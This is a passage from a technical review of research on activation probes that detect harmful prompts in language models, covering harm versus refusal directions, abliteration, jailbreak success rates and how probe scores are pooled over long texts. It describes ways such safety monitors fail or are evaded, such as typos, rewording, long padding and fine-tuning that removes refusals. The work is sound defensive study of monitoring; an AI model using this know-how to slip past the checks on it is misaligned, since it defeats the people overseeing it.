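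The probes also did worse on new data. Shah and colleagues used the highest of the 55 probe scores to classify each prompt, and tested this method on harmful prompts from HarmBench and on school mathematics problems. Accuracy averaged 0.65 across Llama's layers. The method did well on the mathematics problems but missed many of the harmful prompts, especially when it used the earliest and latest layers.

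Despite the low rank, a second direction also holds information about harm. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the hidden states and trained a new probe on what remained. Average accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, and average AUROC from 0.97 to 0.96. The new probes were also close to parallel, with one direction accounting for at least 84% of their energy in every layer.

### Is a flat boundary enough?

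Scoring with a direction assumes that harmfulness is linear, meaning a flat boundary in activation space can separate harmful texts from harmless ones. Using one direction or a small subspace also assumes that harmfulness is low-dimensional, meaning a few directions carry most of the information about it. Either assumption could hold without the other.

Llorente-Saguer's study provides good evidence for linearity in plainly worded prompts. It covers 12 models from four families, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Each family includes a base model, a chat model, and an "abliterated" version of the chat model with the refusal direction removed. Llorente-Saguer fitted each direction on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. The tests also used harmful prompts from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from XSTest. The ranking-based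 method had an average AUROC of 0.982, and results were similar on Qwen3.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters.

The test prompts were all single requests in clean English, with no jailbreaks. The datasets also differ in ways unrelated to harm. AdvBench prompts end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts usually don't, so a classifier using only the final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting, but less obvious differences may remain. Even random directions had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.74, after reversing any that ranked the prompts backwards. Prompt length may explain part of this, because max pooling over more tokens tends to produce larger values. However, AUROC averaged at least 0.975 for each source of harmful prompts when they were compared with XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words. The scorer was therefore not just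 detecting such words.

On the same test, at a 1% false positive rate, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2% of harmful prompts and WildGuard caught 99.6%, compared with 79.7% for the linear scorer. Both guard models are much larger and had far more training data, so the gap does not show that a curved boundary was necessary.

Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026) tested curved boundaries more directly in *AlignTree*, again on prompts. Their system computes how far the last token's hidden state lies along a refusal direction at every layer. It also uses support vector machines, classifiers that can draw a curved boundary by comparing a new hidden state with labelled examples. The researchers train one for each layer at each of eight token positions (the first three and last five of the prompt) and keep the most accurate. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many small decision trees, combines all these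 numbers into a score.

They then trained simpler versions of the system. The figures below are the percentages of attacks that succeeded on two sets of attack prompts, so lower is better.

| Model | Attack set | No defence | One refusal direction | Several refusal directions | AlignTree, flat boundaries | AlignTree, curved boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MalwareGen | 91 | 89 | 29 | 61 | 4 |
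| Qwen2.5-0.5B | PromptInject | 50 | 52 | 53 | 43 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MalwareGen | 9 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PromptInject | 43 | 44 | 32 | 18 | 18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | MalwareGen | 24 | 21 | 25 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | PromptInject | 50 | 54 | 53 | 29 | 40 |

The rise in attack success from 50% to 54% in the bottom row suggests that the figures are noisy by several points, because a filter that only blocks prompts cannot make attacks more successful. Curved boundaries made a large difference on MalwareGen with the smallest model but almost none on Llama, and flat boundaries did better on Gemma. Even the "flat" version is not purely linear, because a non-linear random forest combines its numbers.

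Goren and colleagues conclude that non-linear signals improve on a single refusal direction, and the table supports this. The table is much weaker evidence that harmfulness is non-linear in general, because simply using several refusal directions cut the success rate on MalwareGen from 89% to 29% on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

### How many directions are there?

One way to measure dimensionality is to remove a direction and see whether another can replace it. Llorente-Saguer did this on four chat models and got a very different result from Shah and colleagues. Removing the difference of means and fitting a new direction reduced average AUROC to 0.598 with max pooling and to 0.780 with the last token in the chat template, although the values in another table in the paper average 0.71 for what appears to be the same last-token test. Llorente-Saguer concludes that each way of extracting hidden states concentrates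 the harm signal in one direction.

However, one study removed the difference of means, while Shah and colleagues removed the direction of a trained probe. Removing the difference of means makes the two classes' averages identical in everything that remains, so in the worked example above, no other direction can separate the classes. Removing the discriminant direction, which is closer to what Shah and colleagues did, leaves a separation of 0.74 standard deviations in that example. A large drop after removing the difference of means is therefore partly a result of the test itself, and is only weak evidence that the signal was concentrated.

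Comparing ways of extracting the vector gives better evidence that more than one direction is useful. On the same chat-formatted prompts, the directions fitted to max-pooled and last-token vectors were about 73° apart, and each had an AUROC near 0.99 on the kind of vector it was fitted to. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the max-pooled vectors and fitted a new direction, AUROC changed by no more than 0.02. It is still unclear whether the two directions represent one underlying feature or two.

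In their study of self-harm posts, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros infer that Gemma-3-4B's signal is "spread across the activation space" instead of lying in one direction. They fitted a logistic probe and a difference of means on each of four models. On the harder of their two datasets, which has 400 posts, Gemma had the best probe, with an AUROC of 0.817, but the smallest separation along the difference of means, at 0.71 standard deviations compared with 1.26 for Llama 3.2-1B. On the other dataset, Gemma's probe reached 0.969, and its separation was again the smallest of the four models.

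A logistic probe also scores along a single direction, though, so Gemma does have a direction that separates the posts fairly well, but it isn't the difference of means. If scores follow bell curves, a separation of 0.71 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.69. This gap can arise, as in the worked example, when the difference of means gives too much weight to numbers that vary a lot within each class. The result is a good reason to be wary of the difference of means, but not evidence against linearity.

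Wollschläger and colleagues make a stronger case against a single direction, but their evidence concerns refusal, which may be separate from harmfulness. They search for directions that change the model's behaviour rather than directions that separate labelled prompts. They adjust a vector r until adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. They also penalise any change that removing r causes in the model's answers to harmless requests.

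They then extend the search to several vectors at right angles to each other, b₁ to b_N, and require every combination λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N with no negative λ to have the same effects. These combinations form a cone. Unlike a subspace, the cone excludes the opposites of its directions, which would weaken refusal. They found cones with more than one dimension in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, which means that many different directions can control refusal in the same model.

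Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, provide evidence that different types of harm share something inside a model. They study outputs, and they change the model's weights instead of fitting directions. For each weight W, they compute W × ∂L/∂W, where L is the negative log probability of a harmful response. This estimates how zeroing the weight would affect the model's ability to write the response. They then zero the weights that help most with harmful responses, except those that also matter for ordinary tasks.

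Zeroing about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights (roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in Llama-3.1-8B) sharply reduced StrongREJECT scores under several jailbreaks, with limited loss of general ability. Zeroing weights chosen using only malware examples also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. Zeroing random weights of similar size did not have this effect.

Orgad and colleagues' result supports the idea that types of harm share some mechanisms, but not that a single harm direction exists. They describe the weights they disrupted as necessary but not sufficient for harmful responses, and do not claim to have found the whole mechanism. They also report that the altered models can still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. A score based on a prompt's hidden states depends on that recognition, so it may rely on a different mechanism from the one they disrupted.

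### Does the model use the direction?

Good separation on a test set shows that hidden states contain information that correlates with the labels, but not that the model uses this information to produce its answer. The information may come from a difference between datasets, as with the full stops in AdvBench. Even if it concerns harm, later layers may not use it. Because quite different directions can separate the same prompts, good separation also cannot identify which of them, if any, affects the answer.

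Abliteration changes a model's behaviour by removing the direction that makes it refuse, but it barely affects how well Llorente-Saguer's harm directions separate prompts. The AUROCs for abliterated models are within 0.003 of those for the original chat models, on average by family.

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change its hidden states and observe what it writes. Ablation removes the part of a hidden state that lies along a unit-length direction v:

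h′ = h − (v · h)v

For example, if h = (3, 1) and v = (1, 1)/√2, removing the component of h along v gives h′ = (1, −1), which scores zero along v. If removing this component throughout the model makes the behaviour disappear, the behaviour depended on something along that direction. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, h′ = h + αv, to test whether moving hidden states along it is enough to cause the behaviour. The refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found pass both tests.

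The evidence for Shah and colleagues' harm subspace is mixed. They gave Llama 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, and Llama Guard 3 judged 89 of the answers safe without ablation and 91 after ablation of either the whole subspace or its main direction. This small difference doesn't support the idea that the model needs these directions to recognise and refuse harmful requests, since ablation should then have led to fewer safe answers. It also doesn't support the idea that the model needs them to write harmful answers, since there should then have been many more safe ones.

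Steering had a much larger effect. At the best setting, all of Llama's answers were safe, and an automated attack called AutoDAN succeeded 50% of the time instead of 94%. On Qwen2, AutoDAN succeeded every time with or without steering. The Llama result shows that pushing hidden states along this line can change the output, but a large enough push in many other directions might also disrupt harmful answers. Steering with random directions at the same strength would help test this.

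Ablation can also mislead, because a model may have a second route to the same behaviour. Removing one direction then changes little, even if the model normally uses it. Wollschläger and colleagues also show that two directions at right angles are not necessarily independent. Because later layers are non-linear, removing one direction can change how strongly the other appears in those layers, so researchers cannot assume that they have affected only the direction they removed.

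A scorer can still work even if its direction has no effect on the model's output, provided that new texts resemble the ones used for testing. But if the direction reflects phrasing that usually accompanies harm, rewording a request can lower the score without making the answer any less useful to an attacker.

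## Whether a harm direction measures harm, refusal or wording

A direction can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without measuring harmfulness. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, for example, warns that its probe may have separated the prompts by source, topic or phrasing instead.

To choose between these explanations, researchers need prompts on which they disagree.

| What the score might track | A case where it disagrees with harmfulness |
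|---|---|
| Refusal | A jailbreak that the model answers, or a harmless question that it refuses |
| Topic | A question about how doctors treat nerve-agent poisoning |
| Trigger words | A question about how to kill a Python process |
| Phrasing or format | A bread recipe request worded like the dataset's bomb requests |
| Length | A one-line request for a weapon, or a very long harmless question |

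### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Harm and refusal are hard to separate because chat models refuse most plainly harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the exceptions in the chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The researchers compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template that follows it. The template seems to matter for refusal. When they removed the template tokens after the instruction, Llama 3's refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 96% to 58.9%, and the other two models' rates fell by about 15 and 17 points.

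At each position, the researchers separately averaged the hidden states of harmful instructions that the model refused and of harmless instructions that it answered. They then compared these averages with the hidden states of harmful instructions that the model answered and harmless instructions that it refused. At the end of the instruction, most of these hidden states were closer to the average that matched the instruction's harmfulness. At the end of the template, most were closer to the average that matched the model's response. Hidden states therefore grouped mainly by harmfulness at the first position and by refusal at the second.

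The researchers used differences of means to get one direction from each position:

v_harm = μ_harmful − μ_harmless (last token of the instruction)

v_refusal = μ_refused − μ_answered (last token of the template)

In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar value, 0.16, for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

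Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the hidden states of harmless instructions can make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time at its best layer, and the refusal direction did so 100% of the time. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

To distinguish recognising harm from refusing, Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the model has to answer agreeably when it recognises harm. After each instruction, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. With harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". With harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", while subtracting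 the refusal direction did not.

This is good evidence that the directions do different things. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction also causes refusals of ordinary requests, so it does not simply push the model towards agreement. It is less clear that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because "No" could be either an honest answer or a refusal. In a reply under the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, an author says that without the explicit choice of words, the steered model sometimes declines to answer and sometimes says something like "No".

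The researchers also steered different tokens in the two conditions. They applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the added question, but they applied the refusal direction to every input token because it had almost no effect otherwise.

Harmfulness directions also vary with topic. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. In the question task, subtracting this harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" to every harmful instruction in the same category, while subtracting the direction for political campaigning made it answer "No" to only 32% of them. Shah and colleagues found nearly parallel directions using the same collection of questions, but they trained on every token of the prompt, so the apparent number of directions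 may depend partly on which tokens researchers use.

### A detector based on the harmfulness direction

Zhao and colleagues turned their result into a prompt classifier called Latent Guard. It uses the average hidden states of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. At each layer, it takes the hidden state at the instruction's last token and subtracts its cosine similarity to the harmless average from its cosine similarity to the harmful average. It flags the prompt if the average difference over all layers is positive.

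The researchers tested Latent Guard on prompts that each model had handled wrongly. The table gives the percentage that Llama Guard 3 classified correctly, then the percentage for Latent Guard.

| Test prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with a computer-optimised suffix | 100 / 100 | 99.2 / 91.0 | 97.8 / 100 |
| Jailbreaks using persuasion | 0 / 41.6 | 6.8 / 65.0 | 17.8 / 75.0 |
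| Jailbreaks using a role-play template | 76.0 / 100 | 50.0 / 100 | 91.4 / 53.5 |
| Plain harmful prompts that the model answered | 45.5 / 93.9 | 37.3 / 59.3 | 59.4 / 54.6 |
| Harmless prompts that the model refused | 84.4 / 100 | 50.0 / 78.5 | 50.0 / 91.6 |

These results support the idea that a model can detect harm in a request that it goes on to answer. They are weaker evidence of how well Latent Guard would work in a real service, because some of its example prompts came from the same datasets as the test prompts. The refused harmless prompts came from XSTest, and other XSTest prompts were in the pool of harmless examples. Sorry-Bench supplied the harmful prompts that the models had answered and some of the prompts in the harmful pool.

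Latent Guard did much worse on ToxicChat, a dataset that differed more from its examples. The Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions caught 34.0% and 31.7% of unsafe texts and raised more false alarms than Llama Guard 3, which caught 47.2%. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7% but flagged nearly two-thirds of the safe texts.

Adding a few examples from the new domain raised the Qwen2 version's detection of sexual content in OpenAI's moderation dataset from 21.5% to 94.1%. These figures cover only unsafe texts, so they do not show whether false alarms also increased.

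Latent Guard may have an advantage when someone has tampered with the model. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on up to 400 examples of harmful instructions with compliant answers. The model began to answer new harmful instructions, but the harmfulness scores of those instructions barely changed.

### Using refusal as a harm score

Zhao and colleagues note that researchers often use the refusal direction to predict harmfulness. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactivating Alignment*, do this in a system called SENTINEL. They compute the score as

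s = h · r̂

where h is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. They set the threshold two standard deviations above the average score of harmless prompts, which should let about 97.5% of such prompts through.

Researchers can fit a "refusal direction" to prompts labelled by harmfulness rather than by whether the model refused them. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the difference between the average hidden states of 450 AdvBench prompts and 450 Alpaca prompts. A direction fitted this way can mix harmfulness and refusal.

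Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. If the training data contains only harmful prompts that the model refuses, at (3, 3), and harmless prompts that it answers, at (0, 0), the difference of means points along (1, 1).

| Prompt | Hidden state | Harmfulness alone | Refusal alone | Fitted direction, (1, 1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 4.24 |
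| Harmless, answered | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, answered | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 2.12 |
| Harmless, refused | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 2.12 |

All three scores rank the first two prompts correctly. A pure refusal score is low for the successful jailbreak and high for the harmless prompt, while the fitted direction gives both the same score. Adding more examples like the first two would not correct these errors.

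Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this problem occurs in practice. When they projected the full text onto the refusal direction, the scores of jailbreaks and harmless inputs overlapped on Llama 2. SENTINEL therefore first tries to filter out the text that disguises the request. It keeps only the parts of the prompt and the answer that are close in meaning, and averages their refusal scores. The result is a score for the prompt and answer together, which can be computed while the model is still writing.

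Across four models and seven types of attack, no attack succeeded more than 7.33% of the time against SENTINEL, although some succeeded about 90% of the time without it. SENTINEL may work because the remaining fragments resemble a plain harmful request, which the model would refuse, so refusal becomes a useful sign of harm again.

The refusal direction may not capture every refusal either. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that removing this direction reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 68% to 20%, but that harmless prompts the model wrongly refused lay among the prompts it answered. This differs from Zhao and colleagues' result at the end of the template and suggests at least some mistaken refusals involve another direction.

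### When probes learn phrasing

Even a direction that is distinct from refusal may track wording. *False Sense of Security* tests this with prompt classifiers trained on the last token's hidden state in the last layer. Their accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the training datasets. The researchers then trained classifiers on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, and tested them on other datasets. Across seven models, the classifiers caught only 0 to 30.5% of HarmBench prompts and 0.4 to 43.4% of AdvBench prompts, a drop in accuracy of 56 to 99 percentage points. On Dolly, a set of harmless prompts not used in training, accuracy dropped by only 4 to 21 points.

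The researchers looked for the cause with several controls:

- They trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short phrases. Its accuracy on familiar datasets was usually above 95%, so those datasets can be separated without any understanding of harm.
- They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless prompts.
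- They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions of two datasets. The classifiers now flagged at most about 17%, and often close to none.

The second and third controls are strong evidence that these classifiers relied on phrasing. The classifiers also produced many false alarms on XSTest, which suggests that trigger words played a part. Using another layer or a small neural network did not solve the problem.

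Hidden states may still contain information about harmfulness despite the control results. The training data had no harmless prompts worded like the harmful ones, so the classifiers could separate the two by wording alone. When asked directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly on at least 96.5% of prompts in every dataset tested, though this test did not include the altered prompts.

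Accuracy at a fixed threshold can also exaggerate the failure, because a classifier may rank new prompts fairly well but give them all lower scores. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested probes on datasets left out of training. The AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe, which is a large loss but still far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

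### How ordinary typos change the score

*Latent Undertow* also shows that a harm score can depend on spelling. In three models, replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard rotated the hidden state at the edited token by 43° to 56° on average. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

A typo's effect on the score depends on how close it is to the token the probe uses. In Llama-3.1-8B, a typo ten tokens earlier rotated that token's hidden state by 4.7°. Changing a final question mark to a slash rotated it by 26.4°, not far below the average angle of 34.6° between two different prompts.

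Rotating a vector of length R by an angle θ moves it a distance of 2R sin(θ/2), so the score along a unit-length direction can change by at most that much. If R is 10, the limit is about 0.8 for the earlier typo and 4.6 for the slash.

David and colleagues then made an average of 3.3 small edits to each test prompt, including typos, stray capitals and changed punctuation. At a 1% false positive rate, a linear probe on the last token of the user's message caught 85.4% of malicious prompts, down from 97.4% before the edits. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925.

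Pooling several tokens helped, but the best method depended on where the typos were. The table shows how many percentage points each probe's detection rate fell at a 1% false positive rate.

| What the probe uses | A few edits, mostly near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All tokens, processed by a small neural network and averaged equally | 0.3 | 16.8 |
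| All tokens, with learned weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| All tokens, keeping the largest values | 0.5 | 3.9 |

A neural network applied only to the last token lost 12.5 points in the first test, so a more flexible classifier did not make up for using only one token. The best fix for a last-token probe was to add about 30 fixed tokens after the message, score the last one, and discard them all before the model answered. Detection was then 98.65% with typos and 99.26% without. Training on prompts with typos raised detection on such prompts only to 93.8%.

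Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that the models understood the prompt with typos as the same request in 94.6% of cases. The lower scores therefore mostly reflect sensitivity to spelling, although heavy typos also made the models comply with some requests they had previously refused.

### Controls that separate the explanations

Matched pairs are the most direct way to rule out wording. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes six datasets in which the two examples in each pair share all their text except the words that decide the label. This largely rules out format, length and general phrasing. The researchers also tracked words that kept appearing under one label and used them under the other in later pairs, so that no single word would predict the label. In the policy-violation dataset, the same content appears once with a rule it breaks and once with a rule it doesn't, which also rules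 out topic.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) uses a version of XSTest with matched harmful and harmless prompts. A probe limited to surface features had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance, while a probe on the model's internal values separated the prompts. This is good evidence that models represent something about harmfulness beyond those surface features, but a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca may not detect this information.

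Hard negatives are harmless prompts that share topics and trigger words with harmful ones, so they can test whether a direction responds to those features rather than to harm. They are less useful for testing whether it responds to phrasing if they come from a separate dataset with its own style. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged hard negatives far more often than ordinary prompts, so topic or wording probably still affected its scores.

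Leaving out whole datasets, as in *Latent Undertow*, tests whether a probe depends on patterns specific to one dataset, but not whether it depends on patterns that many datasets share. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) combined this test with an instruction after each prompt asking the model to classify the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, asking for the labels "malicious" and "benign" raised AUROC by 3.8 points on average, and asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised it by 3.6, so the improvement did not depend on attack-related words in the instruction. However, the prompts themselves still contained trigger words, and David and Fomin do not claim that their probe measures true harmfulness.

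Testing a model before its chat training helps rule out learned refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that probes can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in such models, while the signal that produces refusals is stronger after chat training. But the probes could still be detecting wording. In *False Sense of Security*, probes on models without chat training failed on new datasets about as badly as probes on chat models.

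Interventions give better evidence about refusal because they can change refusal while the harm signal stays the same. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 16 strongly identified a prompt as harmful, yet changing how the model ran one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer. This happened for six combinations of prompt and layer, while 170 other refusals did not change. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports the opposite test, in which greatly strengthening a harm-recognition direction did not cause refusals when the model lacked the components that carry the refusal signal.

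These interventions do not rule out an effect of wording, because phrasing could affect a direction that the model uses to assess harm. A convincing test would fit the direction on matched pairs and then intervene on it.

Most of this evidence concerns prompts. Kadadekar compared safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, which is the equivalent of a matched pair for outputs. *HARC* extends the harmfulness and refusal directions to the tokens of the answer. Its hypothesis is that when a jailbreak stops a model from refusing, the model may still represent harm internally as it writes the answer.

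## Combining token scores over a long text

A probe scores each token, and a rule combines those scores into one score for the whole text. The choice of rule matters most in long texts, where a harmful request may take up a few tokens among hundreds of thousands.

### Five rules

Let z_t = w · h_t + b be the raw score of token t, before the sigmoid, in a text of T tokens.

| Rule | Score for the whole text |
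|---|---|
| Mean | (z₁ + … + z_T) / T |
| Maximum | The largest z_t |
| Exponential moving average | The largest e_t, where e_t = αz_t + (1 − α)e_{t−1} |
| Attention weighting | a₁z₁ + … + a_T z_T, where a_t = exp(m_t) / (exp(m₁) + … + exp(m_T)) |
| Maximum of rolling means | The largest (z_{t−k+1} + … + z_t) / k |

For a linear probe, the mean of the token scores equals the score of the mean hidden state, so the mean rule is the same as mean pooling. The maximum rule differs from max pooling, which happens before scoring.

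Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced the moving average for prompts because dangerous content can be a tiny part of a long input, and noise then obscures it in a mean. The moving average starts at e₀ = 0 and moves a fraction α of the way towards each new token's score. They set α = 0.5, which gives the latest three tokens 87.5% of the weight.

In attention weighting, the probe computes a second number, m_t, from each hidden state. These numbers determine the token weights a_t, which add up to 1.

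The maximum of rolling means is the highest average score over any k neighbouring tokens. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, using windows of 40 tokens. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) uses windows of 16 tokens to score prompts together with their answers. Constitutional Classifiers++ also averages scores over a sliding window, so that one token's stray high score does not get a whole answer flagged.

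### A worked example

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which ten harmful ones in a row score +5 and the rest score −1. A second text of the same length is harmless, but one token scores +5 and the rest score −1. In the table, attention weighting uses m_t = z_t, so tokens with higher scores get more weight.

| Rule | Text with ten harmful tokens | Harmless text with one stray token |
|---|---|---|
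| Mean | −0.94 | −0.99 |
| Maximum | +5 | +5 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | +5.0 | +2 |
| Moving average, α = 0.1 | +2.9 | −0.4 |
| Attention weighting | +3.8 | +0.7 |
| Best ten-token mean | +5 | −0.4 |

The mean barely distinguishes the two texts, and the maximum doesn't distinguish them at all. The highest ten-token mean separates them most clearly, partly because the window is as long as the harmful passage. A 40-token window would lower the harmful text's score to +0.5, and a five-token window would raise the harmless text's score to +0.2 because of the stray token.

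Cunningham, Peng and colleagues apply the sigmoid to each token's score before averaging, so a token with a raw score of +20 has hardly more influence than one with +5. Without the sigmoid, the +20 token would raise the moving average to +9.5.

### What happens as the text gets longer

If the ten harmful tokens are in a text of 900,000 tokens, attention weighting gives a score of about −0.97, down from +3.8. Each of the other tokens has a small weight, but together they have nearly all of it. For the ten harmful tokens to get half the weight, their m_t has to exceed that of the other tokens by about 4.6 in the 1,000-token text and by about 11.4 in the longer one. A probe trained on short texts may never learn such a large gap.

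Using the maximum token score causes more false alarms as texts get longer, because every extra token is another chance of a stray high score. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless 1,000-token text would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a harmless 900,000-token text 59% of the time. A threshold chosen on short texts can therefore be too high for the mean and too low for the maximum on longer texts.

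### Google's tests on Gemini prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested rules of this kind on prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not on its outputs, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained each probe on hidden states from halfway through the model, using 3,175 examples, all short prompts except for 41 multi-turn conversations.

The researchers then tested the probes under nine conditions. They made the long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, by surrounding a coding question or an attack request with code from public repositories. They placed the attack request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

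| Group | Test conditions | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts | Short prompts; long prompts | 50 |
| Attacks | Short prompts; long prompts; multi-turn conversations; known jailbreaks; requests rewritten as stories | 5 |
| Harmless security questions (hard negatives) | Short prompts; multi-turn conversations | 2 |

For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on validation data. They also used this data to set the threshold. It contained only short prompts.

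The table shows some of the results as percentages. The weighted error covers all nine conditions. "Rolling attention", the design selected for further study, applies attention weighting within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

| Scorer | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
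|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5 | 8.20 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.55 | 75.41 | 1.73 | 5.41 | 8.63 |
| Attention weighting | 0.0 | 3.28 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 3.53 |
| Rolling attention | 1.23 | 11.48 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 2.64 |
| Attention weighting, also trained on long prompts | 1.17 | 4.92 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.7 | 19.67 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 2.04 |

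The mean probe missed almost every long attack, as the worked example would suggest. The attention probe did little better, missing nearly nine in ten. It also flagged no long harmless prompts in Kramár and colleagues' results, although they write that attention probes flag too much on long texts.

The moving average caught nearly all the long attacks but also flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations. This figure is imprecise because the test seems to have had only 61 conversations (the percentages in that column are all multiples of 1/61). Even so, the difference between 75% and 11% is too large to be due to chance.

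Rolling attention avoided both failures on long prompts. It helped much less with attacks spread over several turns, missing about a quarter of them. A ten-token window cannot add up evidence from different turns, although the hidden states inside it may carry information from earlier turns.

### How the weights affect the ranking

The published errors match a calculation that first averages the error rates within each group:

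weighted error = (50F + 5M + 2H) / 57

F is the average false positive rate on ordinary prompts, M is the average miss rate on attacks, and H is the average false positive rate on harmless security questions. The mean probe has F = 0.78%, M = 58.8% and H = 9.8%, which give a combined result of 6.2%. The moving average has F = 7.3%, M = 7.1% and H = 46.1%, which give 8.6%. This is a worse result, even though the moving average catches 93% of attacks on average, compared with 41% for the mean probe.

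With two sets of ordinary prompts and five sets of attacks, one extra percentage point of false alarms on long harmless prompts counts as much as 25 extra points of misses on any one set of attacks. The researchers justify weighting false alarms so heavily on the grounds that real attacks are rare. A company that screened prompts for human review instead of blocking them could reasonably prefer the moving average.

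An appendix gives results with the weight for misses reduced from 5 to 1, which raises the thresholds. The rolling-attention probe then flagged only 0.37% of long harmless prompts, but it missed 9.96% of long attacks and 69.61% of the requests rewritten as stories. Its weighted error was 0.88%, lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 1.32%. Flash has the lower error when the weight is 5, so which of the two does better depends on how heavily misses are weighted.

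### Matching the training rule to the scoring rule

The moving average's problems probably come partly from training. Both linear probes are trained on the mean of each prompt, and the moving average is applied only when scoring new prompts. Training keeps the average score of a harmless prompt low but still allows single tokens to score high, and a rule that takes the highest value picks up those tokens.

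Another comparison in the Gemini tests supports this explanation. Kramár and colleagues developed MultiMax, a rule that gives each token several scores, takes the maximum of each score over the text, and adds up the maxima. When they trained a probe with attention weighting and switched to MultiMax only for scoring, the probe flagged 43.97% of long harmless prompts and 70.49% of harmless security conversations. When they also used MultiMax in training, these rates fell to 7.76% and 3.28%.

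Matching the rules did not always prevent false positives. A larger version trained with MultiMax, with 20 scores per token instead of ten, still flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts. The selected rolling-attention probe flagged far fewer of them, which suggests that averaging over a window also helps.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar mismatch outside safety. Its directions for truthfulness and sentiment were fitted on the last token of each text. Scoring every token and taking the maximum gave a lower AUROC than scoring the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. The experiment did not include directions fitted on all tokens, so it provides little evidence about how well the maximum works when directions are fitted and scored on the same tokens.

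### Training on long texts

Attention weighting can find a short request in a very long text if its training data includes long prompts. It missed 1.34% of long attacks when trained with such prompts, compared with 87.88% when trained without them.

The drawback is that training costs are 22 times higher. A million-token prompt has a million hidden states at each layer. If each state contained 2,048 two-byte numbers, one layer would take up about 4 gigabytes per prompt. The full set did not fit in the memory of Google's chips, so the researchers had to move data in and out during training.

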